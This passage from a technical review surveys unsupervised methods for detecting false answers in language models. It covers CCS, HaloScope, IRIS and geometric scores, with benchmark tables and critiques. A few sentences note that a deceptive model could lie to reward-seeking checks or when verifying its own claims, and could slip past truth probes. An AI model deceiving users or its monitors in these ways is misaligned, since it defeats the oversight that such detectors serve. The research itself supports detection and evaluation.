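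In tests with four models on four question-answering datasets, Geometric Volume had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 10 of 16 comparisons. It scored higher with all four models on science questions, but with only one on a set of medical questions. In a separate test on TriviaQA, its average AUROC rose from 0.705 with five samples to 0.752 with twenty.

A large volume indicates that the model is uncertain about a question, but not which of its answers to distrust. Phillips and colleagues rank individual answers with a second score, Geometric Suspicion, which combines three measures:

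- the average squared distance to the answer's five nearest neighbours
- the distance from the average of all the answers
- how much the answer relies on archetypes that the other answers rarely use

For each measure, they count the answers that score at least as high as the one in question, including itself, add one, and divide by 21. They then add up the logarithms of the three results and multiply the sum by −2 to get the answer's suspicion score. The score ranges from zero, for an answer that is the least extreme on all three measures, to 14.1, for one that is the most extreme on all three and so gets 2/21 each time.

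Replacing the model's default answer with the least suspicious sampled answer reduced the share of false answers by 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo on K-QA, a set of patients' medical questions. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the same change increased the share by half a percentage point. Both tests excluded questions on which the sampled answers were all correct or all wrong.

The ranking depends on how many of the samples are right. When fewer than half of the samples were false, the false ones tended to be more isolated and farther from the centre. When more than three-quarters were false, the pattern reversed, so the true answers looked more likely to be false.

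### Do true answers lie closer together?

Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, studied how the embeddings of true and false answers to the same question are arranged. They put 200 questions about events in 2020 and 2022, such as who won Wimbledon, to ten base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 150 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the answers as true or false, and a separate embedding model turned them into 384-dimensional vectors.

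True answers tended to lie closer together, but the groups overlapped heavily. The average distance between a true and a false answer was only 1.13 times the average distance within the groups. Ricco and colleagues used the labels to find the direction that best separates the groups, which raised the ratio to 7.26. With 150 points in 384 dimensions, some direction will separate almost any labelling, even a random one, so a test on new answers is more informative.

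In that test, they used two-thirds of the answers to each question to classify the rest, with an accuracy of 87.2%. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are false with the share of false answers flagged, was 90.7%. However, 80.9% of all the answers were false, so flagging every answer would have given an accuracy of 80.9% and, if F1 treats false answers as the target, an F1 of about 89%. For Mistral-7B, flagging every answer would have been more accurate than the method (87.6% against 86.8%).

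Onofri's (2026) conference slides, also titled *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, list accuracies of 71.0% for INSIDE and 78.5% for semantic entropy on the same data. Both are lower than the accuracy of flagging everything. Onofri cautions that the tasks differ, because his team's method starts with labelled answers to the same question.

Ricco and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come mainly from unstable retrieval of facts the model knows. But they dropped the 22% of questions that had fewer than five true or five false answers. This excludes questions that a model almost always gets wrong, which are the most likely cases of missing knowledge or a learned misconception. A few right answers out of 150 could also be lucky guesses.

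### Distance from a decision boundary

Geometric signals of uncertainty can also be found within a single answer. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem in image classification. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will still label a photograph of a horse as one or the other. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise such inputs.

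A language model's last step is also a classifier, with one class per token in the vocabulary. Each token *v* has a vector of output weights w_v, and its logit is w_v · z + b_v, where *z* is the final activation and b_v is a constant that is zero in many models. The token with the highest logit is *t*. Liu and colleagues adapt two scores and treat a low value of either as a warning.

**Weight proximity** measures how well the activation lines up with the chosen token's weights:

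w_t · (z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖

Here μ is the average activation in training. That average is usually unavailable, so Liu and colleagues instead use the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary. If all the constants b_v are zero, this point is the origin, and weight proximity is the highest logit divided by the activation's length.

**Boundary distance** measures how far the activation would have to move before another token *c* tied with *t*. The ties form a flat surface, and the distance to it is the gap between the logits divided by the length of the difference between the weight vectors:

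D(c) = [(w_t − w_c) · z + b_t − b_c] / ‖w_t − w_c‖

To compute the score, Liu and colleagues divide each distance by ‖z − μ‖ and average the results over the alternative tokens. For both scores, they then average over all the tokens in the answer.

In the earlier example of Canberra and Sydney, the activation (8, 6, 0) has length 10, the logits are 8 and 6, and the weight vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Weight proximity is 8/10 = 0.80. The distance to the boundary is 2/1.41 = 1.41, or 0.14 after dividing by the activation's length. When the model wrote 12 into the unused third entry, normalisation shrank the first two entries to 3.1 and 2.3. Weight proximity then drops to 0.31 and boundary distance to 0.05, so both scores reflect the loss of confidence that extra length can cause.

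Liu and colleagues tested the scores on three datasets of reasoning problems: CSQA (common sense), GSM8K (school mathematics) and AQuA (algebra). In the table, "Llama" is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and "Qwen" is Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

| AUROC | Llama, CSQA | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, AQuA | Qwen, CSQA | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight proximity | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
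| Boundary distance, all tokens | 0.682 | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.715 | 0.772 | 0.771 |
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Semantic entropy, three samples | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |

Both scores beat perplexity in every column, by 0.015 to 0.097. Limiting boundary distance to the most likely alternatives added at most about 0.01, and choosing how many to include required labelled data. On the larger Qwen3-32B, boundary distance still beat perplexity on all three datasets, but weight proximity did slightly worse than perplexity on GSM8K.

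The comparison with semantic entropy is less convincing. It uses only three samples, and two written solutions can reach the same result by different routes. Counting how often the final number or letter recurs would be a stronger baseline for these problems. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method's advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

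Boundary distance can reflect uncertainty about wording rather than about the fact, a weakness that semantic entropy was designed to avoid. A model may assign similar probabilities to starting its answer with "Canberra" and with "The capital", which puts its activation close to a boundary even though both openings lead to the same answer.

### Errors that repeat

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, semantic entropy is zero and the other sampling scores fall to their minimum. When asked who has won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA-7B answered "the Detroit Red Wings" in every sample, but the correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. The EigenScore for these answers was −2.63, the same as for a question the model answered correctly every time. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy cannot detect consistent errors learned from training data or lies told in pursuit of a reward.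 Cho and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA's common misconceptions.

Agreement among samples also doesn't mean the model is certain. If a model gives a one-token answer with 90% probability, ten samples will all agree about 35% of the time. INSIDE used a temperature of 0.5, which exaggerates differences in probability. If the model has only one alternative answer, this temperature raises the probability from 90% to about 99%, and all ten samples will agree about 88% of the time.

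*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) therefore also records the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. These probabilities, like distance from the decision boundary, may reveal mild doubt even when all ten sampled answers agree. But an answer that recurs in every sample usually has a high probability, so the gap between logits is large and the activation is far from the boundary. When the model strongly favours the wrong answer, there is little doubt to detect.

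Disagreement among sampled answers can also make a model appear uncertain when it knows many correct answers, as it might for a question such as "Name a city in Australia".

### The cost of sampling

Generating the extra answers accounts for most of the time EigenScore adds. Ten answers take less than ten times as long as one because the model can process them together. Computing the score and clipping the activations add only 0.06 seconds per question.

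Semantic entropy also requires comparing the meanings of the sampled answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes up to 90 judgements. The paper proposes a Bayesian estimate to reduce the method's computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* proposes trained probes as a substitute that takes little computation.

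The single-answer scores are much faster. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ordinary generation took 31.94 milliseconds per token, and boundary distance raised this to 32.71.

| Method | Answers per question | Additional work |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | up to 90 judgements of meaning |
| EigenScore | 10 | 0.06 seconds per question |
| Geometric Volume | 20 | embedding the answers, then 2,000 optimisation steps to find archetypes |
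| Weight proximity | 1 | about 2% more time per token |
| Boundary distance | 1 | about 2% more time per token |

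## Clustering and consistency between paired statements

The scores described so far are all based on a guess about how falsehood affects activations, such as spreading them out or making samples disagree. Other methods search a large set of unlabelled activations for a natural division into two groups, in the hope that one will correspond to true statements and the other to false ones.

### Contrast pairs

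Clustering raw activations would probably sort them by subject or wording. Burns and colleagues avoid this with contrast pairs, such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". The two texts are almost identical, so most of what their activations contain cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Two differences remain: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. The method removes the first difference and keeps the second:

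1. Complete every question both ways and record the last token's activation each time.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.
3. In each pair, subtract the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation.
4. Divide these differences into two groups.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 5 if the text ends in "Yes" and −5 if it ends in "No". The second is 1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false.

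| Question | "Yes" half | "No" half | Difference without step 2 | Difference with step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | (5, 1) | (−5, −1) | (10, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | (5, −1) | (−5, 1) | (10, −2) | (0, −2) |

The "Yes" halves average (5, 0) and the "No" halves (−5, 0). Subtracting these averages removes the first entry, and the sign of the second then separates the questions.

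Real activations have thousands of entries, so the method needs a way to find the right direction. The simplest way is to take the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most, and split the differences at zero along it. Burns and colleagues also searched for a direction along which the differences form two clusters.

### The loss of contrast-consistent search

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) finds its direction by training a probe, but without labels. The probe converts each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the text is true. Write p⁺ for the "Yes" half and p⁻ for the "No" half. Exactly one of them is true, so the probabilities should add up to one. The first part of the loss penalises any departure from this:

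consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

A probe that always gives 0.5 would satisfy this perfectly and tell us nothing. The second part therefore requires at least one of the two probabilities to be low:

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Training minimises the sum of the two parts, averaged over all pairs. For the question about Canberra, different outputs would have these losses:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
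|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row, the average is 0.85, which means "Yes" if high probe outputs stand for truth. But the last two rows have the same loss and give opposite answers, so training doesn't determine whether high outputs stand for truth or falsehood.

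Burns and colleagues suggest using conjunctions to identify which side is true and which is false. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The side where this joined statement falls should be the false one. They describe this only as possible in principle, and their reported accuracies still depend on labels to identify the sides.

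The experiments covered ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, with equal numbers of each answer. These are the average accuracies over five models:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 62.8% |
| The model's own answers, adjusted to be half of each kind | 67.2% |
| First principal component | 70.1% |
| Search for two clumps | 70.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
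| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% |

CCS also transferred well. It averaged 71.8% when trained only on Amazon reviews, so it was probably not just relying on a quirk of each dataset.

Burns and colleagues hoped that CCS would find the correct answer in a model's activations even when the model's output is false. To test this, they put absurd answers before each question, including one that gave human life expectancy as ten years. This cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, so the added text may have disrupted the model's answers without making it output statements that its activations represented as false. These CCS results also used activations from the part of the network that processes the question. With activations from the part that produces the answer, CCS accuracy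 fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

### Any feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions can behave consistently under negation. This weakens the case for CCS, which assumes that few features other than truth do so.

A probe can reach the lowest possible loss even if its answers depend only on whether the question has an even number of letters. The same is true of any rule *h* that gives each question a 0 or a 1. If the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is also zero because one of them is always zero.

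A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on any chosen set of questions reverses the probe's answers but leaves the loss unchanged. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9. The proof uses a symmetric version of the confidence loss, because the original favours low outputs. Choosing which questions to reverse can therefore turn any probe into any other classifier with the same loss.

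The theorems show that the CCS loss does not favor truth over any other feature that the probe can express. They don't show that CCS will learn a rule based on even numbers of letters. A linear probe can find only features that the model represents along some direction, and few models are likely to have a direction for that rule.

In practice, which direction CCS finds seems to depend on how much the activations vary along it. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each part of the loss in turn, using Llama-2-7B and five datasets on which CCS does well. Accuracy averaged 96% with both parts, 94% with only the confidence part, and 65% with only the consistency part, even though the consistency part encodes the logic of negation. The confidence part pulls the probe towards directions with high variance because it penalizes outputs near 0.5.

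Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why the first principal component does almost as well as CCS. Let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" halves along some direction. Both average zero after normalisation, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The first two terms are large when the halves lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term increases the variance when the halves have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Finding the direction of greatest variance therefore favors confidence and consistency, much as the CCS loss does. In line with this, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found that the two methods' predictions agreed more often than their accuracies alone would explain.

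Schouten and Bloem propose finding a direction along which the sum of the two halves of each pair varies little compared with the halves themselves. This problem has an exact solution, so the method avoids the dependence on random starting values that made CCS results vary widely on some datasets (71% on one, with a standard deviation of 14 points). The solution also gives an eigenvalue for each candidate direction. These eigenvalues can show that several features fit about equally well, but not which of them is truth.

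### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested whether label-free methods would detect a more prominent feature instead of truth. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Three methods (CCS, the first principal component and a standard clustering algorithm) classified the reviews well without the added words, but their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when the words were included. The principal component and the clustering algorithm mostly separated Banana prompts from Shed prompts, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values. A substantial number of those probes identified the word with 100% accuracy.

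The added word is the same in both halves of a pair, so a feature that represents only the word should cancel out when one half is subtracted from the other. According to Laurito and colleagues, the word still matters because a model can also represent combinations of features. For example, the toy activation could have a third entry, which is 3 when "positive" appears with Banana or "negative" with Shed, and −3 otherwise. Subtracting the "negative" half from the "positive" half then gives 6 for a Banana prompt and −6 for a Shed prompt. Truth contributes only 2 or −2, so the direction of greatest variance separates Banana prompts from Shed prompts.

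Somebody's opinion is a more realistic distractor. When the prompt included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random, the methods predicted Alice's view and did poorly on the review itself. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, was resistant to a single statement of her opinion but not to several repetitions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out that the probe could be detecting only whether the word at the end matches the one in Alice's opinion, rather than representing her beliefs.

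Another test left out Alice's opinion on the final question. The examples described her as someone who sorted texts by topic, disliked capitalism, and always gave the wrong answer for companies. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, while the other two methods mostly stayed accurate. This result seems fragile, because Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three other models.

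A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained information about truth. The label-free methods found a different feature because it was more prominent.

Real data have prominent features of their own, even without an added word like "Banana". In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used political statements that fact-checkers had rated, in which political leaning was unrelated to accuracy. They asked Llama-3.1-8B about either the accuracy or the political leaning of the statements. Most methods, including CCS and the first principal component, found political leaning even when the question was about accuracy. Combining several unlabelled predictors, or adding labels from an easier task, helped only partly.

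### Cluster normalisation

The toy example also suggests a fix, which is to average the Banana and Shed prompts separately. Among the Banana prompts, the third entry is always 3 in the "positive" half and −3 in the "negative" half, so subtracting each half's average removes it. Doing the same for the Shed prompts leaves only truth.

The method of Laurito and colleagues does this without knowing what the distractor is. It averages the two activations in each pair, which cancels the difference between the true and false statements but keeps what they share, such as the added word. It then clusters these averages and normalises each cluster separately. The table shows accuracy on the film reviews with Mistral-7B.

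| | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words, first principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion, CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion, first principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The repair recovers more than half of the lost accuracy on random words. With Alice's opinion, it helps CCS but hardly changes the principal component. Before the repair, most of the CCS probes on Mistral did no better than chance on the reviews, but only a few tracked Alice's opinion, so the others at chance had presumably tracked some third feature.

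The method needs each cluster to contain some questions whose answer is "Yes" and some whose answer is "No". If every answer in a cluster were "Yes", truth would be constant within that cluster, like the distractor, and normalisation would remove both.

Cluster normalisation also doesn't stop accuracy from depending on how the prompt frames the question, even when no distractor is present. On a set of true and false claims, the principal component scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.79 when the prompt introduced a careful "Professor Smith" who avoids common myths. Cluster normalisation changed neither figure, and a probe with labels scored 0.81 either way. If the method were finding the model's own knowledge, mentioning a professor should make little difference. Laurito and colleagues conclude that their method cannot distinguish what a model knows from what it attributes to a character.

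### HaloScope

Contrast pairs require questions with two opposite answers, which rules out most of what a chatbot writes. HaloScope, by Du and colleagues, works on ordinary generated answers. It treats them as a mixture in which a share π is false and the rest is true, and tries to work out which is which:

1. Record the last token's activation for each answer in the pool, and subtract the pool's average.
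2. Use singular value decomposition to find the *k* directions along which the activations extend furthest from the centre.
3. Give each answer a membership score, (1/k) · Σ σ_j · (f · v_j)². Here *f* is the answer's activation, v_j is one of the directions and σ_j is its singular value, which gives the strongest directions more weight.
4. Mark answers with scores above a threshold as false and the others as true.
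5. Train a small neural network on these estimated labels, and use it to score new answers.

Whether false answers lie farther from the centre, as the membership score assumes, can depend on how many there are. Suppose all true answers sit at one point and all false ones at another, four units away along a single direction. The centre shifts towards the larger group, which gives these squared distances from it:

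| Share of false answers | True answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 |
| 75% | 9 | 1 |

The score can't separate true answers from false ones when there are equal numbers of each, and it marks the wrong ones when most answers are false. The problem would be less severe if false answers were widely scattered instead of forming a compact group. Du and colleagues expect most answers to be true in practice.

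Their results with Llama-2-7B-chat were strong:

| AUROC | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.940 |
| CCS, trained on the same answers | 0.680 | 0.636 | 0.513 | 0.804 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.622 | 0.732 | 0.632 | 0.739 |
| Perplexity | 0.568 | 0.721 | 0.695 | 0.785 |

The network in step 5 improved on the membership score in all four cases. This is plausible despite mistakes in its labels, because a classifier can average out errors that don't follow a pattern. On TruthfulQA, a classifier trained on correct labels for the whole pool reached 0.810, only slightly more than HaloScope.

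Du and colleagues tuned HaloScope on 100 labelled answers, which can help it avoid settings that would mark the wrong group. The TruthfulQA pool had only 512 unlabelled answers, about five for each labelled one. Du and colleagues also compared AUROCs to decide which part of a layer to read, and chose different parts for Llama and OPT. Comparing HaloScope with a classifier trained only on the 100 labelled answers would show how much the unlabelled pool adds.

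HaloScope's directions seem to carry over between datasets. Directions from TriviaQA gave an AUROC of 0.763 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.786 for directions from TruthfulQA itself. But the network still trained on TruthfulQA answers, so the comparison doesn't test a finished detector on unfamiliar questions. Du and colleagues acknowledge that HaloScope is less accurate when the pool and the test data differ greatly.

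### IRIS

Labels can also come from the model itself. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) introduces IRIS, which prompts a model to reason step by step about whether a statement is true and then give its confidence as a number. That number becomes a soft label, which can take values such as 0.8 instead of only 0 or 1. A small neural network learns to predict the label from the activation at the last token of the model's reasoning.

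Because the model's confidence is sometimes wrong, the training target for each statement is a mixture of the soft label and the network's current prediction. With a weight of 0.8 on the label, for example, a label of 0.6 and a prediction of 0.9 give a target of 0.66. The loss also penalises very confident predictions that differ from the label.

Srey and colleagues tested IRIS with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three collections of statements:

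| Average accuracy | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 90.4% | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| Asking the model to reason and decide | 87.5% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| CCS | 63.2% | 56.9% | 56.8% |
| The IRIS network, trained with true labels | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% |

The HaluEval2 figure may overstate IRIS's performance. On one of the benchmark's five subjects, IRIS and two supervised classifiers all scored exactly 93.22%, which could happen if each gave nearly every statement the same label. The gain on True-False is more convincing but small, since asking the model directly already gets 87.5%. Activations helped more in small models. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, IRIS was 12 percentage points more accurate than the model's stated confidence alone.

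CCS scored only 52% on statements about cities in Srey and colleagues' tests, whereas Schouten and Bloem measured 99% on another set of city statements with Llama-2-7B. Srey and colleagues used a multilayer neural network for every trained method, while Schouten and Bloem used a linear probe. This might explain part of the gap, because a more flexible probe can express more of the arbitrary features that satisfy the CCS loss.

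IRIS avoids the problem of orientation by using the model's stated confidence to determine which end is true. This makes it dependent on the model's outputs, which CCS was designed to avoid. If a model is confident in a misconception, IRIS gives it a label close to 1. A deceptive model could also lie when asked to verify its own claim. In these tests, Llama checked statements written by people or other models, so IRIS was closer to getting a second opinion on a claim than to reading the state that produced it.

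### When the division coincides with truth

A division found without labels can match truth only if the model represents whether the text is true. Burns and colleagues note that the model must actually work this out while processing the text, not just be capable of doing so.

The data must also contain enough of both answers. In the toy example, the variance that truth adds to the differences is 16·s·(1 − s), where *s* is the share of questions whose correct answer is "Yes". It is 4 when *s* is 50%, but 0.16 at 99% and zero at 100%. This matters for monitoring, where the question might be "Is this answer correct?" and the answer is almost always "Yes". Canavan and colleagues tested this with sets of computer commands that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and with mathematical solutions in varying proportions of right and wrong. They also mixed mathematics with political opinions, which are neither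 true nor false and should get intermediate scores. No method worked reliably in either kind of test.

Truth must then stand out more than any other feature that could divide the data, which is demanding because truth may account for only a small share of the variation in activations. Methods that don't read activations can face the same difficulty. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for the set of labels that is most coherent according to a model. When the "better" of two poems was secretly defined as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because the model had not learned to associate the sun with quality.

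Adding more logical tests would rule out features such as Banana and Shed, which don't follow the rules for "and" and "or", but it would be less effective at ruling out opinions that the model represents. If a model represents the beliefs of Alice, who is reasonably logical, those beliefs will pass the same tests as the model's own. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues expect models to represent many such viewpoints, because predicting what people write requires knowing what they think. A deceptive model would have a similar reason to represent the false story it wants its user to believe, and that story would also be consistent under negation. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that were actively lying.

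## What the scores respond to besides falsehood

Label-free probes sometimes learned to detect the word "Banana" instead of truth. A score with a fixed formula can't learn the wrong feature, but it is computed from activations that also vary with length, repetition, subject and style. If the false answers in a test set tend to be longer than the true ones, or to concern different subjects, the score can separate the two without responding to falsehood.

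### Changing one property at a time

Yeats and colleagues investigated what the hidden score, matrix entropy and the attention score measure by giving correct answers one flaw at a time. They started with 400 multiplications, 70 questions about the year of a historical event and 80 questions about how often a word appears in a list. Each response restates the question, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They created five kinds of flaw, each at three levels of severity:

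- **Incorrectness:** change the number, by 1 to 999 for products, 1 to 50 for years and 1 to 3 for counts.
- **Under-confidence:** put "probably", "maybe" or "not" before the answer.
- **Irrelevance:** replace the question in the prompt, at the highest level with one from another subject.
- **Incoherence:** give the response two, three or four times, with wrong numbers until the last one, which is correct.
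- **Incompleteness:** cut the response off after 90%, 80% or 70% of its length.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processed all of these texts by teacher forcing, and the AUROCs come from the best of its 32 layers, chosen with labels. These are the results for the largest numerical errors:

| AUROC | Mathematics | History | Counting | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
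| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

In mathematics, the hidden score reached 0.88 even when the product was off by less than ten. In counting, its best layer reached 0.53, which is not distinguishable from guessing because the standard error with 80 questions is about 0.05.

The next table shows the most severe version of each of the other flaws, with the subjects pooled.

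| AUROC | "Not" before the answer | Question from another subject | Response given four times | Response cut off at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.59 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Attention score | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

Yeats and colleagues conclude that different scores respond to different kinds of hallucination, with matrix entropy sensitive to incoherence and the other two to irrelevance and incompleteness. Length and repetition may explain much of this pattern. The incoherent texts give almost the same response four times. Repetition lowers the hidden score, so it ranks these texts as better than correct ones. The extra tokens tend to raise matrix entropy, which detects all of the incoherent texts. Cutting the response short has the opposite effect on both scores. Testing texts that repeat the correct answer four times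 would show whether the contradictions in the incoherent texts affect the scores.

Repetition could also account for the results on irrelevance. A normal text contains the same question twice, whereas a mismatched one contains two different questions, so fewer of its tokens repeat. The hidden score detected the mismatch best at the first layer, where the model has done little processing of the text's meaning. The "not" column doesn't measure hedging, because adding "not" turns a correct answer into a false statement.

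### Why pooling the subjects hides the errors

The scores differ much more between subjects than between true and false answers within a subject. In the pooled test, the three subjects are about equally common, so only a third of the pairs of one false and one true answer come from the same subject. In the other pairs, the answer from the higher-scoring subject almost always gets the higher score. That answer is false in half of the pairs, so these pairs contribute an AUROC of 0.5. The pooled figure should therefore be about

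⅓ × (average AUROC within subjects) + ⅔ × 0.5

The hidden score averages 0.71 within subjects, which gives 0.57, matching the measured figure. Even a score that separated true from false perfectly within each subject would reach only 0.67.

### Comparing an answer with altered copies

Yeats and colleagues remove the differences between subjects with a method they call perturbation normalisation:

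1. Find the tokens that contain the answer.
2. Make copies of the response with slightly different answers. They changed the number by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5.
3. Run each copy through the model and compute its score.
4. Subtract the copies' average score from the score of the original, then divide by the copies' standard deviation.

A correct original should have an unusually low score because all its copies are wrong, but a wrong original should look much like its copies, one of which may even be correct. In an example from Yeats and colleagues, the copies of "11", a wrong answer to 4 × 3, include the correct answer, "12".

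Suppose a correct product scores 10.0 and its copies score 10.3, 10.4, 10.5, 10.5, 10.6 and 10.7. The copies average 10.5 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the normalised score is −3.9. A wrong date might score 20.5, with copies at 20.0, 20.4, 20.5, 20.5, 20.6 and 20.6, which gives a normalised score of 0.3. The raw scores differ mainly because of the subject, but the normalised scores reflect how each answer compares with its alternatives.

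With all subjects pooled, normalisation raised the AUROC on the smallest errors from 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score, from 0.55 to 0.96 for matrix entropy and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score. The hidden score now did better on the pooled set than it had on mathematics alone, because normalisation also removes differences between questions on the same subject.

The method requires locating the answer, which Yeats and colleagues suggest another language model could do. It also requires plausible alternatives. These are easy to produce for a number, and a list of cities might do for "Canberra", but it is hard to say what they would be for a paragraph of medical advice. Given the alternatives, a simpler test is to check which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Yeats and colleagues don't report how their method compares with this test, so the geometry may add nothing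 to it.

Teacher forcing inserts wrong answers that the model would probably not have chosen. When a model makes its own mistake, the wrong answer is usually the one it favours, so that answer might stand out from its copies just as a correct one does. The 0.96 therefore shows that the method can detect answers that conflict with the model's calculation, but it may be much worse at detecting errors in the calculation itself.

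### Labels that favour short answers

The labels in a test can also depend on something other than truth. Many studies mark an answer as correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, possibly with other words in between. Dividing the length of this sequence by the length of the answer gives the precision *P*, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives the recall *R*. The score is 2PR/(P + R).

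*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. It answered, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813", so *P* is 1/12, *R* is 1 and the score is 0.15. This is below the paper's usual cutoff of 0.3, so the correct answer counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, any answer longer than five words counts as a hallucination. Wrong answers can also count as correct, as when "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

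The paper compared these labels with the verdicts of a judge model, GPT-4o mini. On Natural Questions, Mistral-7B-Instruct was right 7.8% of the time according to word overlap and 39.0% according to the judge. Human raters agreed far more with the judge, although the 200 answers they checked came from cases where the two methods disagreed. The choice of labels also changed how well the detectors seemed to work:

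| AUROC on Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B, word overlap | Llama-3.1-8B, judge | Mistral-7B, word overlap | Mistral-7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| EigenScore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Hidden score | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.628 | 0.508 |
| Length of the answer | 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.934 | 0.634 |

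With word-overlap labels, counting tokens beat every other method in the table. Switching to the judge's labels lowered EigenScore's AUROC by 0.13 on Llama and 0.20 on Mistral. Perplexity's AUROC fell by 0.27 on Mistral but hardly changed on Llama, where it rose on TriviaQA from 0.733 to 0.789.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) explains why such labels are worse than randomly noisy ones. Random labelling errors pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5, but errors that depend on something that also affects a detector's score can make that detector look better or worse than it is.

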